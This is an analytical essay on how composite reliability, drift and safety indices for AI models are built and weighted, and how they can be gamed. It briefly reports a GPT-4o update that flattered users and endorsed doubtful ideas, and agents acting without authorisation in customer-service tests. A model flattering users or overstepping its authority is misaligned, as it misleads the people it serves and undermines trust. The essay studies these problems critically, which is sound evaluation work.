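A different drift score starts from written rules. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proposes giving each agent a contract, which sets out the conditions for starting a task, rules that must hold throughout, limits on what the agent may do, and steps for recovering from a breach. The drift score combines rule-breaking with change in the agent's mix of actions:

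drift = 0.6 × (1 − compliance) + 0.4 × JS divergence from a reference session

Compliance is the weighted share of rules the agent is following. The reference is a session in which the agent kept to its contract.

Most of this drift score measures how well an agent behaves now rather than how far it has moved from a baseline. An agent that follows every rule but now searches a database where it used to ask the customer can score at most 0.4. An agent that has broken a fifth of its rules every day since launch scores at least 0.12, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

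### Scoring obedience to rules

Bhardwaj's reliability index adds two further measures to compliance and drift:

reliability = 0.35 × compliance + 0.25 × (1 − drift) + 0.20 × 1 ÷ (1 + E) + 0.20 × S

E is the number of violation events. S is stress resilience, which is compliance under difficult conditions divided by compliance under normal ones.

In a hypothetical session, an agent has 95% compliance, a divergence of 0.10 from its reference, one violation event and a stress resilience of 0.9. Its drift is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, and its reliability is 0.333 + 0.233 + 0.100 + 0.180, or about 0.85.

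The index counts compliance twice, once directly and once as the main component of drift. Substituting the drift formula into the index gives compliance a total weight of 0.50 and the change in the mix of actions only 0.10. Violation events and stress resilience also depend on whether the agent follows its rules, so about 90% of the index measures obedience to the contract. An agent can therefore score very well even if its contract leaves out the most important rule.

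The other two terms, the violation count E and stress resilience, have odd properties. The first violation event lowers the score by 0.10, the second by about 0.03 and the third by less than 0.02, regardless of how serious each one is. Because E is a count and not a rate, a long session will tend to score worse than a short one. Stress resilience is a ratio, so an agent that follows half its rules in all conditions gets a perfect 1.

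Bhardwaj tested the framework on seven models from six vendors, in 1,980 sessions. Every model had a reliability index above 0.90, but the rate at which models recovered after breaking a rule ranged from 17% to 100%. Recovery isn't a separate term in the index, so a company choosing a model by this index would learn little about a difference that could matter a lot in practice.

The index's high reported values are also hard to explain. The monitoring software detected between 5.2 and 6.8 minor violations per session. If each one counted as an event, the event term would contribute only about 0.03 of its possible 0.20. The index could then hardly exceed 0.83, unless agents followed their rules better under stress than under normal conditions. The reported values are probably based on a narrower count of events.

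Readers of the first paper couldn't easily check this, because it withheld several formulas under a patent claim. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the claim has been withdrawn and publishes the formulas and default weights in full. It also emphasizes that stress resilience differs from the rate of recovery, because other descriptions of the framework had confused the two.

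The framework also has a pass mark that doesn't depend on the index. The company chooses a probability p, a tolerance δ and a number of steps k. With p at 0.95, δ at 0.1 and k at 3, the agent must get through at least 95% of sessions without breaking any hard rule. There must also be at least a 95% chance that whenever compliance with the softer rules drops below 90%, it recovers within three steps. The pass mark is more useful than the index for a deployment decision, because good behaviour elsewhere can't make up for breaking a hard rule.

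The second paper also tests another common way of reaching one number, multiplying the reliabilities of several agents. If two agents check the same work and each fails 39% of the time, multiplying gives a 15% chance that both fail, which is right only if their failures are independent. In an experiment with 18,000 tasks, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that two copies of the same model failed together on 90% of the tasks where either failed. At that overlap, agents that each fail 39% of the time would fail together on about 37% of tasks, so the second agent adds almost no protection. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly.

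### Why safety stays out of one average

Rabanser and colleagues measure twelve aspects of reliability and combine eight of them into an overall score:

consistency = (outcome + trajectory + resource consistency) ÷ 3
robustness = (fault + environment + prompt robustness) ÷ 3
predictability = 1 − Brier score
overall reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) ÷ 3

Consistency covers whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money. Robustness is the share of an agent's accuracy that remains when tools fail, data formats change or the user rewords the request.

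Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds on every run or fails on every run, and should score 0 if it succeeds half the time. But each agent had only five runs per task, so an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average.

An earlier preprint of the paper contained a mistake in this calculation. Four readers, whom Rabanser and colleagues thank, were able to spot it because the formula was published.

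The index measures predictability with the Brier score because that score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The index's dimensions are meant to be independent of capability, but the Brier score depends partly on accuracy. An agent that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence gets an overall score almost 0.05 higher than an equally consistent and robust agent that is right 74% of the time and always states 74%.

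Safety has its own score, based on a standard definition of risk:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium-severity one as 0.5 and a high-severity one as 1. On the customer-service tasks, violations included charging the wrong amount and changing a booking without authorisation.

Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of the overall average because the worst harms are rare, and averaging would hide them. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 each on consistency, robustness and predictability, and causes severe harm in one task in 100 (invented figures). Its safety score is 0.99. Averaging all four scores gives 0.8475, while an otherwise identical agent that never causes harm gets 0.85. The difference is too small to alert a reader that one agent is dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues therefore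 treat safety as a hard constraint, so gains on other scores can't offset any worsening in it.

The argument also applies to the safety score. An agent that causes severe harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a trivial violation in 4% of them. Reporting safety separately prevents good results on other measures from offsetting a poor safety score, but a user still needs to know how many violations were severe. Rabanser and colleagues report this for the customer-service tasks, though they acknowledge that using an AI judge to identify the violations raises reliability concerns.

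The overall score weights its three parts equally by default, and users are advised to look at the individual measures that matter most to them. For example, a company that needs an audit trail might care a great deal about whether an agent follows the same steps every time, while a novelist using one for ideas might prefer variation.

### What the indices count as reliable

The Alignment Quality Index, proposed in 2025, scores how clearly a model's internal activations for safe content separate from those for unsafe content. It uses activations instead of behaviour, so it might reveal a problem in a model whose answers are acceptable. But Kaplan's experiment is a reason for caution, because training on correct medical advice shifted an internal reading a long way without making the model's answers less aligned.

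The other four indices use the words "reliability" and "stability" for quite different things.

| Index | What a high score means | Calibration | Change over time | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite Reliability Score | confidence is informative and accuracy survives altered questions | a third of the score | not measured | answer keys only |
| Agent Stability Index | the agents behave as they did at first | a tenth | the whole score | rate of human intervention, under 7% |
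| Bhardwaj's reliability index | the agent keeps to its contract | not measured | a tenth | people write the rules |
| Rabanser and colleagues' overall score | the agent behaves the same way each time and its confidence is informative | part of the Brier score | not measured | answer keys only |

An agent that completes only 10% of its tasks could still get a perfect or nearly perfect score on all four indices. This would happen if it always succeeded on the same tasks, however the user worded them, stated 100% confidence for those and 0% for the rest, followed the same steps every time, and broke no rules. The indices exclude capability by design, so a buyer has to check separately whether the agent can do the job.

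Suppose an update lets the agent complete 60% of its tasks, using new methods that its rules allow, while its consistency and its confidence in its results stay the same. The Composite Reliability Score and Rabanser's score would not change. Bhardwaj's index could fall by up to 0.10 because the mix of actions has changed. The Agent Stability Index, which is meant to warn of decline, could fall far enough to set off its alarm.

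None of the four indices measures whether people approve of the answers. The Agent Stability Index comes closest, since people who override an agent presumably disagree with it, but Rath simulated those people too. The pharmacy's customers or the insurer's reviewers could reject far more answers than they did a year ago, and most of these indices wouldn't change. Counting obviously misaligned answers would include human judgement, but it would require paying labellers and dealing with their disagreements, how strictly they judge, and changes in their standards over time.

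## What a single index hides

Governments and international organisations have long used composite indices to rank countries on development, competitiveness and innovation. In 2008 the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which treats an index as a series of decisions about which parts to include and how to rescale, weight and combine them. In an index of AI models, each of these decisions can change which model ranks first, but the final score doesn't show this. A company that uses the index to approve models for deployment also has to set a pass mark.

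### Choosing the parts

Many people who build indices give every measure the same weight to avoid arguing about weights. Each topic's influence then depends on how many measures it happens to have. Four of the eight measures in Rabanser and colleagues' overall score concern consistency, so a plain average would give consistency half the weight. The researchers avoid this by averaging within each group first. Two of the consistency measures concern the steps an agent takes, so the researchers merge them before averaging the group.

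Overlapping measures cause a similar problem. Suppose an index gives equal weight to ECE, the Brier score, AUROC and customer approval. The Brier score already reflects calibration and discrimination, so the index counts both twice.

Two highly correlated measures in an index may still measure different things. The European Commission handbook gives the example of an e-business index in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. An analyst could treat these as two measures of one quality and reduce their weights, or treat them as two stages of adoption and give both full weight. The analyst can't make this choice from statistics alone, because it depends on what the index is meant to measure.

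Averaging can also hide differences between models that are visible in results on individual tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared 16 combinations of a model and its supporting software on nearly 5,900 tasks. One underlying dimension explained 67.1% of the variation in benchmark scores but only 32.0% of the variation in results on individual tasks. The paper concludes that benchmark averages hide independent dimensions of performance. However, some of the gap between the two percentages is probably due to chance, which affects a single task more than an average over many.

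### Rescaling and rank reversal

The Composite Reliability Score (CRS) measures calibration relative to the worst model in the comparison, so adding a model can reverse the ranking of two others. In an invented example, model A has an ECE of 0.02 and scores 0.70 on both robustness and uncertainty. Model B has an ECE of 0.04 and scores 0.80 on both. The table shows their scores before and after someone adds a badly calibrated model.

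| Worst ECE in the comparison | Calibration part, A | Calibration part, B | CRS, A | CRS, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

A leads in the first comparison and B in the second, although neither model has changed. B also moves from the bottom of the middle tier to the top tier.

The order changes because rescaling alters how much a change in ECE affects the CRS, even though the official weights stay at one third each. When the worst ECE is 0.05, lowering a model's ECE by 0.01 adds as much to its CRS as raising its robustness by 0.20. When the worst ECE is 0.20, the same reduction adds only as much as raising robustness by 0.05.

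Other common ways to put scores on one scale also depend on which models are compared. Min-max rescaling gives the worst model 0 and the best 1, so it can turn a trivial difference into a large one. Standardising measures each score in standard deviations from the average, which gives extreme results more effect on the index. Ranking isn't distorted by extreme results, but it discards the size of every difference.

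A builder can prevent these reversals by using fixed reference points. If an ECE of 0.10 always scores 0 and an ECE of 0 always scores 1, adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores. The builder still has to justify the choice of 0.10, because it affects the ranking. A and B tie at that value, but a zero point of 0.08 would put A ahead and one of 0.12 would put B ahead.

Salla and colleagues checked whether their ranking held when they changed the weights, removed each dataset in turn and resampled the data. They didn't test whether it also holds under other ways of rescaling calibration, which they left to future work.

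### Why a weight isn't the same as influence

The weights in a weighted average act as exchange rates between its parts, though readers tend to interpret them as measures of importance. If calibration has a weight of 0.1 and stability 0.2, a one-point gain on stability offsets a two-point loss on calibration. How much each part influences the final ranking also depends on how widely the models' scores vary on it and how closely it correlates with the other parts.

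Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure influence as the average fall in the variance of the index if one part were held fixed:

influence of a part = variance of (average index value at each score on that part) ÷ variance of the index

When the relationship is a straight line, this equals the squared correlation between the part and the index.

They illustrate the problem with a dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, each with a weight of one third. Suppose the three are unrelated, but the scores for publications have seven times the variance of the others. Publications then account for 78% of the variation in the index, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for these two, but the shares of unrelated parts have to add up to 100%.)

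The dean can rescale the scores so that all three vary equally, but correlation can still make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each accounts for about 66% of the variation in the index and publications for only 23%. The shares now add up to more than 100% because teaching and administration overlap. Staff who do well on one usually do well on the other, so the index counts that overlap twice.

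Paruolo and colleagues found similar gaps between weight and influence in published indices. The 2009 Human Development Index, which ranked countries by health, education and income, gave school enrolment a weight of 11% and income a weight of 33%. Their measured influences were almost equal, at 81% and 84%, because countries that did well on one part mostly did well on the others. In the Sustainable Society Index, two parts had the same weight, but one had an influence of about two thirds and the other less than a tenth. Some parts of that index were negatively correlated, so they partly cancelled each other out.

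Changing the weights often can't give each part of an index its intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would do this for five indices. In four of them, at least one weight had to be negative, so improving on that part would lower the overall score.

The same measure helps explain why the CRS ranking seemed stable. We recalculated the averages from the published parts and found that each part alone accounts for more than 90% of the variation among the ten models. The main reason is that the three smallest models do badly on everything, so almost any weights would leave them at the bottom.

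Among the other seven models, the calibration and uncertainty scores are almost unrelated, so the choice of weights matters more. Salla and colleagues tried giving extra weight to calibration and to robustness, but not to uncertainty. Giving uncertainty half the weight and the other two parts a quarter each would move Gemma 2 from sixth place to fourth.

### How good scores cover for bad ones

In an average, a high value on one part can make up for a low value on another. In Rath's Agent Stability Index, calibration stability has a tenth of the weight. If it falls from 1 to 0 and every other measure stays at 1, the index falls only to 0.90, well above the alarm threshold of 0.75. If all three measures of behavioural boundaries, which include new kinds of error and human intervention, fell to 0 instead, the index would still be 0.80. For the same reason, Kaplan's overall score did not reflect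 large falls in two behaviours.

A pass mark for the average doesn't guarantee a decent result on each part. With three equally weighted parts and a pass mark of 0.80, a model can pass with 0.40 on one part if it is perfect on the other two. It can reach 0.60, the lower cut-off in the CRS, with 0 on one part and 0.90 on each of the others.

Whether an index should let a high score on one part offset a low score on another depends on what the parts measure. A buyer might reasonably accept slightly less stability for much better calibration. But no amount of consistency makes up for regularly giving dangerous medical advice, so an index that lets one offset the other misrepresents what the buyer wants.

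### One set of scores, several winners

The way an index combines its component scores can determine which model ranks first. In this invented example, three assistants have scores from 0 to 1 for calibration, agreement with human judges and stability over time.

| Assistant | Calibration | Agreement | Stability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.94 | **0.81** | 0.77 | 0.50 |
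| Y | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 | **0.70** |
| Z | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 | **0.79** | 0.65 |

X ranks first by arithmetic mean despite its poor calibration. With this mean, a gain of 0.01 on any part offsets a loss of 0.01 on any other, even if the score that fell was already low.

The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so high scores compensate less for a low one than they do in an arithmetic mean. For X, a gain of 0.01 in calibration offsets a loss of about 0.02 in agreement, because both are changes of about 2%. In a more extreme example from the European Commission handbook, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures and another scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is about 2.1 and the second's is 6.

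A geometric mean is 0 if any part is 0. With the CRS's rescaling, it would always give the model with the highest ECE an overall score of 0, even if all the models were well calibrated. A geometric mean also doesn't fix the problem of unequal influence. The Human Development Index adopted one in 2010 to reduce compensation between its parts. Paruolo and colleagues found that the index's three parts had similar influence, but that an arithmetic mean would have been just as balanced.

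If the index is the lowest of the three scores, a high score on one part can't make up for a low score on another, so Y wins. A developer can then raise the index only by improving the weakest part. But the index ignores the other two scores, so an assistant scoring 0.70 on all three parts would tie with Y. It also treats 0.65 for stability as worse than 0.70 for calibration, but whether it is worse depends on how the builder rescaled them. And it tends to pick whichever part scored low by chance in testing. If all three true scores are 0.70 and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.03, the lowest estimate will average about 0.675.

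Separate floors set a minimum result for each part. X would fail a floor of 0.60 because of its calibration, while Y and Z would pass. Floors don't need a common scale, because the insurer can set one as a maximum ECE and another as a minimum approval rate. An insurer who uses them assumes that nothing makes up for a result below the floor and that a result just below it is much worse than one just above. Floors don't rank the models that pass. More floors increase the risk of rejecting a good model by chance, just as more frequent testing for drift produces more false alarms.

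Finally, an evaluator can publish the three scores as a profile and leave the weighting to users. This avoids assumptions about trade-offs, but it doesn't always identify the best model. Here no assistant is at least as good as another on all three scores, so the choice depends on what the user values.

The ranking can be very sensitive to the choice of weights. X leads when calibration, agreement and stability are weighted equally, but Z overtakes it if calibration's weight rises from 33% to 35% and the other two share the rest equally. Y leads if the weights are 40% for calibration, 10% for agreement and 50% for stability. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes benchmarks that let users choose their own weights from a permitted set, with each choice producing its own ranking. A buyer doesn't have to settle on one set of weights if the same model leads under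 every set they consider reasonable.

### Combining rankings instead of scores

Builders of an index can avoid putting its measures on a common scale by ranking the models on each measure and combining the ranks. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) offers eight ways to do this, borrowed from voting theory, with each measure treated as a vote on the order of the models.

Comparing assistants in pairs by which one wins on most measures can produce a cycle. In the invented table, Z beats Y on calibration and agreement, Y beats X on calibration and stability, and X beats Z on agreement and stability. Their average ranks are equal, because each assistant comes first once, second once and last once. To choose between them, the builder needs to weight the measures unequally or use the size of the differences, which ranks don't include.

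*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports circular results like this in published data on 23 older language models and 57 exam subjects. On the formal logic exam, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures (accuracy, response time and answer length), Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. At least one such cycle appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects, but 23 models form 1,771 possible trios, so this doesn't mean that most comparisons are circular.

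Average ranks avoid cycles but make the order of two models depend on which others are included. Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2 to a comparison of 15 models on world history questions, all of which were more accurate than Llama-2. Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, partly because Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5. Adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects. In an example from the European Commission handbook, removing the last of four countries completely reverses the order of the other three.

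These problems are related to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. It applies when a method has to turn any possible combination of rankings into one consistent overall ranking, with at least three models and two measures. No method can then meet all of these conditions:

- If every measure ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the measures rank those two models.
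- No single measure always decides the result.

Gordienko and colleagues argue that benchmarks don't have to handle every possible combination, because measures are related in systematic ways. Suppose the models can be arranged in a line, perhaps from smallest to largest, so that results on each measure are best at one point and get steadily worse away from it. Accuracy might be best at one end and speed at the other. With an odd number of measures and no ties, majority comparisons then always give a consistent ranking. The invented assistants don't meet this condition, which is called single-peakedness. In the paper's tests, it held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures (41%). It is easier to meet with fewer models, so a builder has to check it again whenever models are added.

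The other way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to use scores instead of rankings. As *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains, the theory of collective choice also covers scores and grades. If the scales are fixed, the order of two models in a weighted average depends only on their own scores, so adding a third model can't reverse it. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't prove that every index is flawed. But to use scores, the builder must decide how much of one quality is worth how much of another, the judgement they hoped to avoid by using ranks. The CRS requires that judgement and still allows rank reversals, because its calibration scale isn't fixed.

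### How certain the ranking is

Errors in the parts carry over into the index, and rescaling can magnify them. The highest ECE in the CRS study was 0.062, so an error of 0.005 in another model's ECE changes its calibration part by 0.08 and its CRS by about 0.027. Three of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the published ranking are only 0.01, and Salla and colleagues acknowledge that differences this small aren't meaningful. An error in the worst model's ECE is more serious because it changes every other model's calibration part.

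Suppose two models have true index values of 0.79 and 0.77, and the index is the average of three parts, each with a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent, the index has a standard error of about 0.017, and a test will rank the weaker model first about one time in five. The better model also has a 28% chance of reaching a pass mark of 0.80, even though its true value is too low. If an evaluator calculates all three parts from the same answers, their errors may be correlated, and averaging then removes less of the noise.

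Collecting more data reduces these errors but not the uncertainty about how to build the index. The European Commission handbook illustrates this uncertainty with the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight measures such as patents and internet use. The handbook ranks 23 countries using five ways of choosing the weights. Finland is first or joint first under all five, but Norway ranges from fifth, when each country gets the weights that favour it most, to 16th, when the weights come from experts' comparisons of the measures.

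The handbook recommends recalculating an index many times with different components, rescaling methods, weights and ways of combining them, and with plausible errors introduced into the data. The builder can then report a range of ranks for each country or model. "Between second and sixth" is less convenient than "third", but a buyer can see from it whether the difference from a rival depends on an arbitrary choice. The builder can also work out which choice causes most of the variation and focus on justifying it.

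A ranking that stays the same under all these changes can still be misleading. For instance, if every version of the index leaves out human approval, they may all give the top rank to a model that customers dislike.

### When one number is justified

An index lets colleagues see the trade-off between measures and challenge it. Some statisticians would publish only the separate measures, because they consider any weights arbitrary, but the insurer still has to buy one assistant. If it sees the profile and chooses Z over X, its choice is consistent with giving calibration more than about 34% of the weight, assuming the other two parts count equally. If nobody writes that weighting down, the next manager may use a different one without noticing. The handbook accepts that a composite can be valid without objectively correct weights, provided that the whole process is transparent.

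Combining measures can also make a ranking more reliable. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that spreading a fixed number of tasks across several kinds of benchmark averages out advantages that a model has in only one setting, while using more tasks from the same benchmark doesn't. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that tasks within a benchmark often share sources and design choices, so adding more of them may not stabilise a ranking.

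Averaging several measures into one index works best when they all measure the same quality, such as general ability to complete tasks, because their errors then tend to cancel. Calibration, approval and stability are different qualities with no shared true value for an average to estimate, so anyone who combines them has to justify how much weight each one gets.

The weights in an index can be based on costs. The insurer combined two measures into one number when it weighed the £1 cost of a check against the £4 cost of a mistake, and another company could substitute its own costs. The weights in the published AI indices can't be interpreted this way, so a buyer has little basis for deciding whether they are right.

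Some harms are unacceptable whatever the benefits elsewhere, which is also why Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their average. The insurer could first reject any assistant that falls below a minimum accuracy on serious questions, then compare the rest by expected cost. Combining minimums with an average limits how far strong results can offset weak ones and still lets the insurer reach a decision. The minimums have to apply to the original measures, because an assistant could reach a minimum index score by offsetting poor accuracy on serious questions with good results elsewhere.

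Even a well-designed index needs evidence that it predicts what its users care about. The insurer could check whether assistants with higher scores later cause fewer complaints and costly corrections. The handbook advises first removing from the index any part that also appears in the outcome, as human intervention did in Rath's simulation. If the remaining parts don't predict the outcome, the insurer shouldn't use the index to choose an assistant.

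## How an index fails when it becomes a target

An index can mislead without anyone trying to cheat, for example by leaving out customer approval. Someone games an index when they try to raise the score instead of the quality it is meant to measure, by changing the formula, the test or the model. A better formula can correct an honest mistake, but a developer who wants a high score will look for weaknesses in the new formula too.

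### Capability that passes for safety

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 12 tests of general ability into one capability score for each of 26 chat models and compared it with the models' results on safety tests. The correlation was 0.82 for a test of moral knowledge and 0.81 for a test of common misconceptions. A developer could raise both results by training a larger model and advertise the gain as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), however, more capable models did worse.

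For calibration, the answer depended on the measure. The table shows how strongly two calibration measures correlated with accuracy across models.

| Measure | Chat models, exam questions | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.955 | 0.985 |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.201 | 0.152 |

The Brier score splits into three parts, and one of them, outcome uncertainty, depends on accuracy, which explains the difference. Ren and colleagues accept the Brier score for comparing ways of recalibrating one model but consider it highly misleading for comparing different models. Rabanser and colleagues' index uses it to compare different models. But a low correlation with accuracy doesn't make a measure good, and a forecaster can manipulate calibration error by making its confidence more uniform.

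The models in that study are now obsolete, but later work supports its general point. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on the benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to rankings on capability tests than to each other. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks tended to rank models similarly if both used an AI judge, and that this mattered more than whether they were said to measure the same thing. Their study didn't cover calibration.

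Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found another case where the result depends on the choice of measure. In the R-Judge benchmark, models read records of agents' actions and say which are unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model flags with the share of the records it flags that are unsafe. Across 20 models, F1 correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge, while the share of safe records a model correctly passed correlated at only 0.16. These correlations are unstable with so few models, and the second had been 0.85 among the first nine.

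F1 also has a weakness like the one that lets a constant forecaster look calibrated. Of the R-Judge records, 52.7% are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" scores

2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Their developers presumably didn't know about this shortcut, but a developer who did could use it.

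### Changing the definition

The World Bank's *Doing Business* index ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the bank had hired to investigate irregularities, reported that staff had looked for ways to raise China's rank in the 2018 edition under pressure from the bank's leadership. They first considered changing the method, then altered some of the data, which moved China from 85th to 78th. One bank executive rejected the report's account of her role. The bank discontinued the index.

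The builder of an AI index can get a similar result without changing the data. In the invented comparison of assistants X, Y and Z, raising calibration's weight from 33% to 35% changed the winner. A developer that publishes its own index can try several sets of weights, or several pass marks, after seeing the results and keep the most flattering choice.

People can also manipulate a ranking by adding models to the comparison pool, because a new model can reverse the order of two others. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) analyses why developers might enter clones of their own models, or weak models that could still win a narrower ranking, such as one for open models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes attacks in which people submit extra models or carefully chosen prompts to change the ranking. It explains why these attacks work by showing that the rankings are equivalent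 to a Borda count, a voting method that adds up ranks.

Removing models can distort a ranking too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It found that the site had silently retired 205 of its 243 public models, while its official list of retirements contained only 47. The site compares models partly through shared opponents, so these removals made some ratings less reliable.

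### Choosing the sample

Someone who can't change the formula may still be able to choose which results go into it. In the last section's example, a model with a true index value of 0.79 had a 28% chance of reaching a pass mark of 0.80 through sampling error. If its developer can test it three times and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 63%.

Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some large companies do something similar. In one month before the release of Llama 4 in 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants there, and providers didn't have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. (Many of the study's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena.)

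If the variants were equally good and differed only by chance, the expected gain from publishing the best of *K* would be

gain = (expected highest of *K* standard normal values) × standard error of one score

For 27 variants, the first factor is about 2.0. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates the gain at about 10 Elo points when people vote, assuming the typical number of votes a model has at launch. Ten points would raise a model's expected win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 51.4%. If a single AI judge with one fixed prompt voted instead, the gain would be 41 points, or a win rate of about 56%. Extra votes reduce the random error from who happens to vote, but not errors from the judge or its prompt.

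Luck alone therefore gave Meta little advantage. The variants may also have differed in how much they appealed to voters, and more votes would make the most appealing one easier to find.

Developers can also select results less visibly by choosing the test settings. A developer could test a model with reasoning on and sell it with reasoning off, which in Kaplan's experiment would have hidden most of the harm.

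### Training on the measure

A developer can also train the model on the test questions or on close substitutes. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may reflect real improvement at the kinds of questions people ask in the arena, but a buyer who asks different kinds of questions can't assume the model has improved for them.

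Access to a benchmark's questions can raise doubts even if nobody misuses it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and that the parties kept this secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but outsiders couldn't check.

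A developer may need to train on only a few of a composite index's tests to change the ranking. Assistant Y had an arithmetic mean of 0.78, behind X's 0.81. Training on the calibration test alone would put Y ahead if it raised that score from 0.70 to 0.78. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a developer's choice of datasets to train on as a form of election bribery. Finding the choice that takes the least effort can be computationally intractable in the worst case, but that difficulty is poor protection in practice, because the researchers could compute the answer exactly for specific benchmark suites.

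### Pleasing the judge

When people or AI models score the answers, a developer can train for whatever the judges like. Llama 4 is again an example. Meta's highly ranked entry in the arena was an experimental version customised for conversation. Customers couldn't download that version, so its rank, though real, didn't apply to the product they could get.

A company can also mislead itself by turning a measure into a training target. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas. The company later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with users. An index that included user approval would probably have recorded it as an improvement.

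### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Aiming at an imperfect measure often helps, so the popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is too strong as a general rule.

Whether selecting for a high score helps depends on the errors in the measure. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and an unrelated error, and a buyer picks the highest score from many candidates. If quality and error both follow normal distributions with the same variance, on average half of the winner's lead over the mean score is error. The winner is worse than its score suggests but still better than most of the other candidates.

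Rare, very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose that one of 1,000 versions of an assistant gives useless answers but gets the highest score by exploiting a flaw in the test. A developer that tests ten versions at random and chooses the one with the highest score has a 1% chance of choosing the useless one. A developer that tests all 1,000 will choose it, so testing more versions makes the outcome worse.

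*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes three regimes, which depend on whether extreme values are more common in the quality or in the error. In the benign regime, choosing higher scores continues to improve quality. In the weak regime, it eventually stops helping. In the strong regime, quality falls as the score continues to rise. Earlier analyses mostly assumed that the error was independent of the quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and find that the nature of the effect doesn't change when extreme values are rare in both. They also give an example in which over-optimisation occurs when extreme errors are common but extreme quality is rare.

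To find out whether an index is safe to optimise, an evaluator should look for the largest errors it can make. These can be large even when the index is accurate on average for ordinary models.

### When the index leaves out something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a result about a machine that optimises a proxy covering only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. In their model, resources are limited, so improving one attribute without end means sacrificing another.

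Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point, with no attribute allowed below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
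|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true value rises at first and then falls below where it started. Someone who compared the two during the first half would have concluded that the proxy worked well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also identify two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any given level. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

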